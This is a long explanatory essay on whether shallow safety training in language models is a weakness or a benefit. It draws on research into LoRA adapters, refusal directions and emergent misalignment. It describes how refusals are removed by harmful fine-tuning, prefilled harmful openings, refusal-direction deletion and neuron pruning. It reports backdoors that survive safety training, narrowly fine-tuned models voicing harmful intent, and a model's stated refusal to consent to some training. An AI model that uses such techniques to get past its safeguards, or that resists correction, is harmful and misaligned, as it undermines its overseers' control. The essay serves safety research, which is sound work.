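# Shallow safety training: liability or asset for AI alignment

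## What safety training changes, and three senses in which it can be shallow

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. Researchers have repeatedly found that it changes a model less than the model's firm refusals suggest. The change may be confined to the first words of a reply, a few directions inside the network, or a very small share of the model's weights. Many researchers call such training shallow and consider it a weakness, since people can easily undo it and the model's older tendencies may survive. Others have started to build on it, because if a small change is enough to make a model behave well, it may also be easier to install, inspect and correct. The two groups disagree partly because they do not always mean the same thing by "shallow".

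### How developers make an assistant

A large language model takes in a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts tokens well across a vast collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues documents and has no particular habit of answering questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes how to get a rough assistant out of a base model by setting up the input as a dialogue and having the model continue the assistant's part. An early version of this method used fourteen sample conversations.

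Developers turn the model into an assistant during post-training, the final part of training. Many now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. It uses the term for a phase, shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training, in which developers mix specialised text such as code, mathematics and sample instructions into general text.

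Commercial developers rarely publish how much of training goes to each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a family of open models from a project led by the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtraining 100 billion. For the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings.

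Post-training of the Olmo 3 reasoning models has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce sample replies. In preference training, it gets pairs of replies to the same request and becomes more likely to write the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

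Models learn to refuse mainly from the sample replies they are trained to imitate. The Olmo team took safety-related requests from three existing collections and used another model, DeepSeek R1, to write the replies. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, these made up 89,642 of the 2,268,468 supervised fine-tuning examples, or about 4%. The share was about 6% in preference training, and the reinforcement learning step drew on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. The model scored 65.8 on the team's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, 67.7 after preference training and 70.7 at the end, so it had acquired most of its safe behaviour by imitating a fairly small set of examples.

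Such examples also help explain why refusals sound so alike. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) points out that people do not naturally write sample replies that give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning does not fill this gap, because a model that nearly always opens with "I cannot" almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never receives a penalty for what it would do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model's later words tend to follow on from its earlier ones, which can concentrate the effect of safety training near the start of the reply.

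Companies train for more than refusal. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI traditionally trained its ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which works badly when a user hides the purpose of a request. They propose training on the safety of the answer instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes models that reason about the company's policies before they answer, with classifiers and monitoring as separate layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that post-training aims to make the models behave in line with a written constitution. Much of the evidence on shallowness, however, concerns refusals in small open models such as Llama 2, from 2023, so applying it to the newer systems requires a further inference.

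### Terms for measuring a change

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The smaller Olmo 3 model has about seven billion, most of them in large grids called matrices. Activations are the numbers that the model computes as it reads, so they change with every word. At the word "lock" in a request, for example, one layer of a model that size might produce a list of 4,096 activations.

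An adapter is a small set of trained parameters that developers add to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. Take the adapter away and the original model is back. The commonest kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, it computes

W′ = W + AB,

where A has d rows and only r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. (Many papers swap the letters, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), which sets the method out term by term, also multiplies the product by a scaling factor.) Training adjusts A and B and leaves W alone. That cuts the trainable numbers from d × k to r × (d + k). With d and k both 4,096, W has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter with r = 1 has 8,192. The number r is the rank. At rank one, the thinnest possible, the adapter can push the output of that matrix along a single fixed direction, and the input decides only how hard. If A is the column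 (2, 1) and B is the row (3, 0), every push has the proportions 2 to 1.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible next tokens. Suppose a safety-trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1 as the first word of a reply, while the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.15. It would be zero if both models gave the same probabilities.

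The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, credit Arditi and colleagues with discovering in 2024 that deleting such directions makes safety-trained models comply. They also prove that this method finds only one dimension of safety behaviour even if there are several, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector. Researchers therefore find a single direction partly because of the method they use, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that one direction fully accounts for refusal.

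### Three senses of "shallow"

Safety training changes a model's word probabilities, and token depth is how far into a reply that change extends. Qi and colleagues measured it with KL divergence. They call alignment shallow when it mainly alters the first few tokens, and deep when the model can recover after its reply has started badly.

Update size can mean either the number of parameters that a round of training changes or the number of independent directions in which it changes them. These counts can differ. A rank-one update can change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix above, while an update to only its 4,096 diagonal entries can have full rank.

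People also call training shallow when the behaviour fails to generalise to new situations or fails to last through later training. Here too, one failure can occur without the other. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites experiments by Hubinger and colleagues with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The bad behaviour was very narrow, since it appeared only in response to one trigger, yet it survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training against attacks.

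An invented example shows that safety training can be shallow in one sense but not in another. A bank wants its assistant to refuse requests for forged payslips. Its engineers train a rank-one adapter with 8,192 parameters that pushes towards refusal at every token, so the assistant breaks off and declines even after beginning a reply with "Of course, here is a template". The update is tiny, but its token depth is large. The behaviour doesn't generalise, because the assistant still helps a customer forge a tenancy agreement, and it doesn't last, because the payslip refusals vanish after the bank trains the assistant further on questions about mortgages. If the engineers had instead retrained all seven billion parameters on replies beginning "I cannot help", they might have made an enormous update that affected only the first three words of a reply.

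In experiments, the size of an update has been a poor guide to its consequences. In an extreme case, researchers changed a model's performance a great deal by training just 13 parameters. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, further trained a safety-trained Llama 2 model on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of seriously harmful replies to a set of harmful requests rose from 0.3% to 18.8% when they trained all the parameters, and to 27.2% when they used LoRA, which makes a smaller update.

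Li and Kim also looked for the parts of the model that refusals depend on. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers when someone tries to get around its refusals. Removing 1.3% of the model's units (neurons and channels) raised the average rate from 10% to 66% and barely changed the model's general ability. Li and Kim think safety training changed more than these units. They write that safety relies on the units but is "not constructed by" them, and in their analysis alignment training also gave new roles to a large share of the other units.

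The idea predates this research on refusals. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) noted that supporters variously cited how few examples, how few parameters or how short a prompt it takes to adapt a model, while critics objected that performance keeps improving with more training. To make the hypothesis measurable, they used the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the pretrained model's help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought a 32-billion-parameter base model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems, where none of the base models they tested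 had reached 30% unaided. They did not test safety tasks, and a short program does not show whether the behaviour lasts.

### Two arguments from one observation

The liability argument runs as follows.

1. Safety training makes only a small change to a base model.
2. What is easy to add is easy to remove.
3. A small change leaves the model's dispositions, its tendencies to act in a certain way across situations that the training did not cover, as pretraining formed them.
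4. So people can strip safety training out cheaply, and where it is missing or does not reach, the older dispositions decide what the model does.

*Beyond Safe Data* calls post-training alignment "fundamentally shallow" because ten adversarial examples can undo it, it acts mainly on the first tokens, it needs few neurons, and a single direction can carry it. The paper also cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues that models under further training revert towards what they learned in pretraining. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training is easy to remove. They trace several kinds of attack to its concentration on the first tokens and conclude that developers should make it deeper.

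Good evidence supports the second premise for refusals. But the premise cannot hold in general, because training also produced the backdoors that *Beyond Safe Data* cites, and those backdoors persisted.

The premise about dispositions is the weaker one. If a model complies when someone switches its refusal off, that shows it kept the knowledge needed to comply, but not that it has a standing tendency to do harm. Marks and colleagues describe, without endorsing it, a picture in which the helpful assistant is a mask on a system with aims of its own. If that were right, safety training might only adjust the mask. In their own account, a base model can simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. A slight change in which character the model plays could then alter its behaviour everywhere. They point to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of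 bad examples, such as insecure computer code, leads a model to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that finding refusal in one place does not show that safety as a whole is "merely an appended filter".

The asset argument starts from the same first premise.

1. Safety training needs only a small change.
2. Developers can keep a small change separate from the rest of the model, so they can inspect it, verify what it does, install it and correct it.
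3. A small change also disturbs the model's other abilities less.
4. So shallow safety training may give developers better control than training that spreads through the whole model.

None of the researchers whose work supports this argument makes all of it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) is the most explicit about installing and correcting. It imagines a vendor who finds a safety flaw in a released model and wants to fix it before the next major version. The vendor trains a patch of fifty made-up "tokens", which customers place in front of every input to steer the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. For Llama 2, the patch adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. The paper reports safety gains similar to those of LoRA adapters about 200 times larger. However, the vendor must already have a safer model to copy, and nobody can read the fifty learned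 vectors as text.

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) conjectures that retraining the whole model changes many directions that are needed for reasoning but not for safety, so a low-rank update should make a model safe with less harm to its reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) likewise proposes LoRA adapters as "plug-and-play" safety patches, but notes that its tests used fixed sets of attacks and no attacker who adapts. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on safety tests, which they attribute to its having to find the relevant directions among many tangled ones.

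Their remedy is relevant to inspection because it starts the adapter from features that people can more often interpret. They use a sparse autoencoder to split activations into these features, then select the ones that differ between safe and unsafe replies. With 0.19% of the parameters trained, a Gemma 2 model reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. Training changes the adapter, however, so it may not stay interpretable. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on a base model's activations can miss what an adapter adds, and recommends training new ones for each adapter. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders usually transfer well from base models to post-trained ones. Both findings could be true, because an autoencoder may reproduce most of an activation and still lose the small part that changed.

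*ShallowDefend* (2026) treats a different kind of shallowness, token depth, as an asset. It trains the model to write an explicit decision line on which the rest of the reply depends. When the researchers overwrote this line in experiments, they found that it controls what follows. A developer therefore has only one line to inspect, but anyone else who can write to that line can control the rest of the reply.

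Verification has the least support. These methods raise the hope of it, but their designers generally don't claim it. *CSULoRA* (2026), which corrects adapters after training by shrinking the parts that depart from earlier safety training, states that its method is not "a formal guarantee of safe behavior". A developer who knows exactly which 8,192 parameters changed still can't tell from that how the model will behave, because its behavior also depends on how they interact with the other seven billion.

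### Easy to change, but for whom?

Both arguments speak of ease without naming the person who benefits from it, and at least four parties have an interest.

Someone who has a model's weights (its learned parameters) may want to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six training steps its attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Developers of open models cannot recall the weights after release, so most of the protection safety training gives comes from how hard it is to remove. Any kind of shallowness that makes removal easier is therefore a liability when defending against someone who has the weights and wants the refusals gone.

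A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data has no such wish and may never notice the loss. Li and Kim's test with Dolly is an example. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, another harmless dataset, raised the rate of seriously harmful replies from 0.3% to 16.1%. The customer's problem is persistence, because they need safety behaviour to last while the model's other behaviour changes. Greater token depth might help.

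Safety training that is hard to change helps stop attackers, but it also makes it harder for developers to correct a model that refuses harmless requests or to update it when a policy changes. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that developers can also restore safety quickly after malicious fine-tuning, which is another way ease of change helps them. But developers keep earlier versions of the model and its training data, and could put more resources into a correction than an attacker would put into an attack. Training that is moderately hard to alter might therefore suit developers well enough.

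The possibility that a model might itself resist correction is so far the most speculative of the four. The nearest thing in Anthropic's system card is a preference stated in interviews, where Claude Mythos 5.1 most consistently answered that it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself. Stating a preference is not resistance, and the company's monitoring found no long-term deception or evasion of oversight. If a future model did try to protect its goals, deep training would be dangerous wherever the developer had trained in the wrong thing, and easily reversed training would be useful. But reversing it would remove only faults that the safety training had introduced. A goal from pretraining would remain even if the developer removed or replaced the whole adapter.

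## Tiny adapters that change a great deal

The arguments for and against shallow safety training both start from the observation that the update is small. But small updates can have large effects, as two sets of experiments from 2025 and 2026 show. In one, researchers raised a model's score in school arithmetic by 15 percentage points by training 13 parameters. In the other, training a single rank-one adapter on bad advice about one subject led a model to give harmful answers about many others.

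### Thirteen numbers

Even the smallest LoRA adapter contains a lot of numbers, because at rank one it still needs one for every row and every column of each matrix it adapts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that comes to about three million. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, get far below this with a method called TinyLoRA, which fixes in advance the directions in which the adapter can push. For each matrix W it computes

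W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, a standard way to split a matrix into the directions along which it acts and rank them by strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest r directions, and r is 2 in the main experiments. The product acts from right to left. Vᵀ measures how much of the incoming activation lies along each of the two input directions, and the bracket mixes the two measurements. Σ scales the results by the strengths that W gives those directions, and U turns them into a change along two output directions. Each P is a fixed r × r matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to vᵤ, and several weight matrices can share one set of coefficients.

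Suppose W is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then U and V are identity matrices, and Σ equals W. Suppose also that there is one random matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (2, −1). If training sets v₁ to 0.1, W′ has rows (3.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.9), so one trained number has changed three entries. In a real model, one trained number can change billions of entries if all the matrices share it.

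Morris and colleagues stored 13 such numbers in bf16, a 16-bit format. Together the numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store the letters of the alphabet. The model they adapted, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 7.6 billion parameters and takes up about 15 gigabytes in the same format.

They trained it on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 arithmetic word problems, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the correct final answer. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers on written answers raised it only to 83%.

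The paper also reports an experiment in which the model trained on 8,523 harder problems, most of them unlike those in GSM8K. The figures from the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because the same untrained model starts from a different score in each.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Test | Untrained | 13 numbers | Larger update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | GSM8K | 76% | 91% | 95% (120 numbers) |
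| Supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K | GSM8K | 76% | 83% | 84% (120 numbers) |
| Reinforcement learning on harder problems | GSM8K | 88.2% | 91.8% | 91.7% (all parameters) |
| Reinforcement learning on harder problems | MATH-500 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% (all parameters) |

For the last two rows, Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from an earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues. The prompt, the grading and the way the model picks its words can each move a score by several points, so part of the 15-point gain in the first row may come from the model learning to answer in the format this test rewards. The gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, is harder to explain that way. Across all six tests in the second experiment, training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the average improvement from training every parameter.

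### Why reinforcement learning needed less room

Morris and colleagues explain the gap between the two training methods by how much information each one asks the adapter to absorb. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which adds up how improbable the model finds each token yₜ of a sample solution to problem x. Every token counts equally. The adapter therefore has to take in the writer's phrasing and layout along with whatever makes the solution correct. The basic form of reinforcement learning instead changes the parameters in the direction

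Σ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × R(y),

where ∇ marks the change that would make a token more likely and R(y) is the reward for the whole solution. When the reward is either 0 or 1, k attempts at a problem carry at most k bits of useful information, one for each verdict. The wording varies from attempt to attempt, so its effects tend to cancel out, while anything that helps the model reach correct answers keeps earning rewards.

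This is a hypothesis, and counting bits does not settle it. Four attempts at each of 7,500 problems, repeated over three passes, give up to 90,000 bits of reward, more than 400 times what 13 bf16 numbers can hold. The argument works only if most of the rewards repeat the same information. It also assumes, for simplicity, that the sample solutions are correct answers the model could have written itself, whereas the supervised runs trained on the dataset's answers. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of imitation from the effect of imitating someone else. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on a model's own outputs might give different results.

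### A short message to a well-read model

A 26-byte update is too small to contain arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the model's parameters and that only the style has to change, perhaps towards longer worked solutions. The update is like a page number, which leads a cook to a recipe only if she has the book. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity depends on the pretrained model in the same way.

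If that is right, the same small update should help a model less when the model has less of what the task needs. The evidence mostly fits. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come close to their best score. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to do equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason, which Morris and colleagues mention, is that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

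*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor et al., October 2026) tested an even smaller version, in which every matrix shares one set of coefficients, on ten models. With one, two or four trained numbers in total, GRPO changed the scores of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B by at most 1.9 points on GSM8K and MATH-500. On the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training four numbers added 6.9 points on MATH-500.

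Llama and Mistral learned from the same rewards when trained with a larger adapter, so a lack of reward alone doesn't explain their weak results with four numbers. LoRA at rank 32 raised their GSM8K scores by about 19 points, although DeepSeek gained little even from LoRA. Early in training, all three models solved only 1% to 3% of the training problems. In at least 90% of cases, all four attempts at a problem earned the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to compare. Kulkarni and colleagues infer that a useful direction for Llama and Mistral is "apparently not in TinyLoRA's random subspace". A tiny update needs a model that can almost do the task, and its few adjustable numbers must affect something relevant to that task.

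Their results also cast some doubt on how much the Qwen model had learned. The base model solved 64.9% of GSM8K problems when it sampled each token according to its probabilities, but 88.0% when it always took the most likely one. Training four numbers raised the score with sampling by 6.9 points and lowered the score without it by 1.3. On this test, the update seems mainly to have made the model's sampled answers more like those it gives when it always takes the most likely token.

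None of this refutes the result with 13 numbers. Kulkarni and colleagues shared their coefficients differently and say that their accuracies need not match those of Morris and colleagues. They also set the learning rate by a fixed rule, whereas Morris and colleagues searched for the best one. But on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Morris and colleagues gained about 4 points from a single trained number, while Kulkarni and colleagues gained at most 1.2 points from up to four.

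### Bad advice through one thin adapter

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task makes a model misaligned well beyond that task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws. According to the summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), about 20% of GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to code then became misaligned, as did about 50% of GPT-4.1's. Some answers were misogynistic, and others expressed an intent to destroy humanity.

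Turner and colleagues looked for a smaller and cleaner way to produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues reuse their set-up, which *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes as a model with a single rank-one adapter. On one matrix of a 14-billion-parameter model, such an adapter has at most tens of thousands of numbers. Turner and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, all written for the purpose by other language models. For example, a user might ask where to keep next year's rent money, and the assistant might recommend putting it all into one volatile share. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, and that one rank-one adapter was enough to cause it.

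Most of these studies measure the effect with the same eight questions, including what the model would wish for and how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, which excludes nonsense. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the misalignment rate for the same answers.

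The misbehaviour is broad but uneven. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Changing the subject between training and testing made little difference, so a model trained on bad medical answers often misbehaved about as much on finance questions. The task mattered more. For example, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved far more on tutoring questions than models trained on harmful critique did.

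Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. A model in this condition gives harmful answers to harmless questions but still refuses most of the requests its safety training covered. A developer who tested only refusals could easily miss the problem.

### A character the model already knew

The usual explanation is that a small update brings out a malicious character that the model learned to write during pretraining. This resembles the explanation for arithmetic and is close to Marks and colleagues' account of post-training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, compared models' activations before and after bad fine-tuning and found features that correspond to "misaligned personas". Strengthening these features made a model behave worse, and weakening them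 made it behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models by steering single features. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination, which is one reason to ask whether different pretraining data could prevent the problem.

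Drake and Eberstadt tested whether such a direction causes misbehaviour or merely accompanies it. They took the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers, then added it to the activations of a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The effect is small, but the first model's bad fine-tuning can't have produced it, because the second model never had that fine-tuning. In another model, trained on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own direction cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, so roughly half of the misalignment did not depend on that direction.

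Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions beforehand. This is another sign that the outcome depends on the model's state before the fine-tuning. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes why narrow training generalises so broadly as an open question.

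### Does a tight limit make things worse?

Cundy (2025), writing for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, suggests a more specific explanation in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* An adapter with little capacity may have no room to learn a narrow skill such as writing insecure code. The easiest way to fit the examples would then be to strengthen an existing trait, so that the model becomes the sort of character who would write such code. Cundy calls this "method-acting". If the idea is right, misalignment should be low at the smallest ranks, where the adapter learns almost nothing, rise at intermediate ranks, and fall again at high ranks, where the adapter has room for the narrow skill.

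Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks between 2 and 512, with three runs at each. Misalignment did peak in the middle, at a rank of about 50. But Cundy points out that the peak was only about 2%, that most of it came from two of the questions, and that some misalignment remained at the highest ranks, where the hypothesis predicts almost none.

Drake and Eberstadt later found a much clearer pattern in the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, though with only one run at each rank. After training on insecure code, 10.4% of answers were misaligned at rank one, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The rate stayed close to zero across several runs in which they trained all the parameters. This supports the idea that a tight limit favours a broad change, but misalignment was highest at rank one, whereas under the "method-acting" account it should peak at intermediate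 ranks. How far training had progressed may partly explain this. At a lower learning rate the rank-one adapter learned nothing, and Drake and Eberstadt attribute the pattern to the overall dose of training rather than to rank alone.

The pattern also didn't extend to the versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which showed no peak at low ranks and whose misalignment stayed at or below about 2%. Training on bad medical advice misaligned the 32-billion-parameter model under both methods, at rates of 25% to 29% with LoRA and 21% to 22% with full fine-tuning. Low-rank training may make broad misbehaviour more likely when the harm in the examples is hidden, as it is in insecure code. But broad misbehaviour can occur without low-rank training, so a developer could not avoid the problem simply by using a larger update.

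### How far does it reverse?

Several groups have found that emergent misalignment is easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour, even if the examples had nothing to do with alignment. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, recovery spread even more evenly than the harm had. Good answers from almost any one of their twelve combinations of subject and task brought misalignment down to nearly zero, whichever combination had caused it.

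Rao and colleagues studied whether a model that has recovered stays recovered. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some models got risky answers, then safe ones, then risky ones again, while others started with safe answers, switched to risky ones, and went back to safe ones. They trained both sequences with a single rank-one adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, and tested the models repeatedly during training.

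Rao and colleagues found that misalignment rose sharply in the risky phase and collapsed after only 40 safe examples. In the rank-one runs, a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and models that had recovered could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They conclude that emergent misalignment exists but may be less robust than earlier demonstrations suggested.

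Their control is a good reason to distrust recoveries that take only a few dozen examples. It is weaker evidence against the broader finding that further training can reverse the damage, since their models still went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Length is also unlikely to explain every recovery, because Askin and colleagues found that tasks as different as tutoring and summarising all worked, although good answers might have been longer than bad ones in each task.

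Rao and colleagues also failed to reproduce a sudden turn in the adapter's direction that Turner and colleagues had linked to the start of misalignment. When they tracked the adapter's path through training, they found that it swung back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects to this type of evidence because comparing successive versions of an adapter yields only correlations. Experiments that add or remove a direction, such as those of Drake and Eberstadt, are stronger evidence, and they support a real internal cause. Such a cause is compatible with behaviour that flips easily, and may even help explain it if training only has to turn one existing trait up or down.

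### From sums and bad advice to safety training

None of the TinyLoRA experiments involved safety, which would probably be harder to train with so small an update. A program can check a sum, but judging whether a reply is safe usually takes a person or another model, so the rewards would be noisier. Models also learn to refuse largely by imitating sample replies, as the figures for Olmo 3 showed, and the 13 numbers did worst when trained by imitation. Safety also requires a higher success rate. A score of 91% is good in arithmetic, but a model that refused 91% of harmful requests would comply with about one in eleven, and an attacker can keep trying. A tiny update could still plausibly draw out refusals that a base model already knows how to write, but these results don't provide an estimate of how small it could be.

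Emergent misalignment is more directly relevant to the dispute, and it is a problem for both sides. According to the asset argument, a developer can keep a small change separate, and it will disturb the model less. A rank-one adapter is a separate set of numbers, and researchers can look for its traces in the activations, but its effects on behaviour were not isolated. Knowing the relevant direction also does not guarantee control over it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the 32-billion-parameter model away from the misaligned direction while it trained on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to about 28%.

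Here a very small change altered how a model acted across situations that its training had not covered, which is what a change of disposition would look like. The liability argument, by contrast, holds that a small change leaves a model's dispositions as pretraining formed them. The evidence does not fit well with the reply that the bad advice merely removed the safety training and exposed the dispositions already there. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models that never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt also found that fine-tuning on code moved their instruction-trained models back towards the base model by similar amounts whether the code was secure or insecure, and some of those models hardly misbehaved. The misaligned character seems to predate post-training, but so do many others, and the update affected which of them the model played.

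It is unclear whether an equally small update could install good conduct just as widely. The broad recoveries that Askin and colleagues observed are some evidence that it could, but their models had already been through ordinary post-training before the harmful examples, so the good examples may only have restored earlier good conduct.

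## Refusals that depend on the first few words of a reply

Qi and colleagues concluded in 2024, from experiments on Llama 2 and Gemma, that safety training can adjust billions of parameters yet change little more than how a model begins its replies. Much of the later research on shallow safety training builds on this finding.

### What a stock opening does

Qi and colleagues sent 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the assistant version of a model that Meta released in 2023, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma assistant began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

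They then took the base version of Llama 2 and wrote the first words of its replies. The model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests when it wrote the whole reply itself, 16.4% when the reply had to start with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase cut the Gemma base model's harmful answers from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so developers could make a model look safe by teaching it only how to start a refusal.

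This shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues paired each request with a harmful answer that a tampered version of GPT-3.5 had written. At each position k in the answer, they gave the chat model and the base model the request x and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer y, and computed

KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ),

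where the dot stands for every token that could come next. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. At the start of a reply the two models disagree strongly about what to write. A few words into a harmful answer they make similar predictions, so the chat model has little tendency to turn back.

A model like this can pass an ordinary safety test. The probability of a harmful reply h is the probability of its first token h₁ times the probability of everything after it:

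P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

In the extreme case that Qi and colleagues describe, the first factor (the probability of the reply's first token) is 0 and the second (the probability of the rest, given that token) is 1. The product is 0, so the model never produces the reply on its own, but it always completes the reply if something else supplies the first token. For a less extreme example, suppose a base model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.8 and then completes it with probability 0.5, which gives 0.4 overall. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, harmful answers become 800 times rarer, but the model is still just as likely to finish one it has begun.

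Llama 2 came partway to this extreme. When its reply was made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model went on to give a harmful reply in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Qi and colleagues use the same weakness to explain two other kinds of attack: searching for text to add to a request so that an agreeable opening becomes more likely, and sampling many replies until one doesn't start with a refusal. In the version of the paper published in 2025, Qi and colleagues add that shallowness doesn't explain every vulnerability.

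### How much the early peak proves

The curve compares a base model with a finished assistant, so it reflects all of post-training, not just safety training. An assistant also differs from its base model in how it greets people and lays out an answer, and much of that shows in the opening words. Qi and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who found that the difference between base models and assistants also shrinks over the course of replies unrelated to safety. An early peak alone is therefore weak evidence about safety training, and the tests that start the reply with harmful text are stronger evidence.

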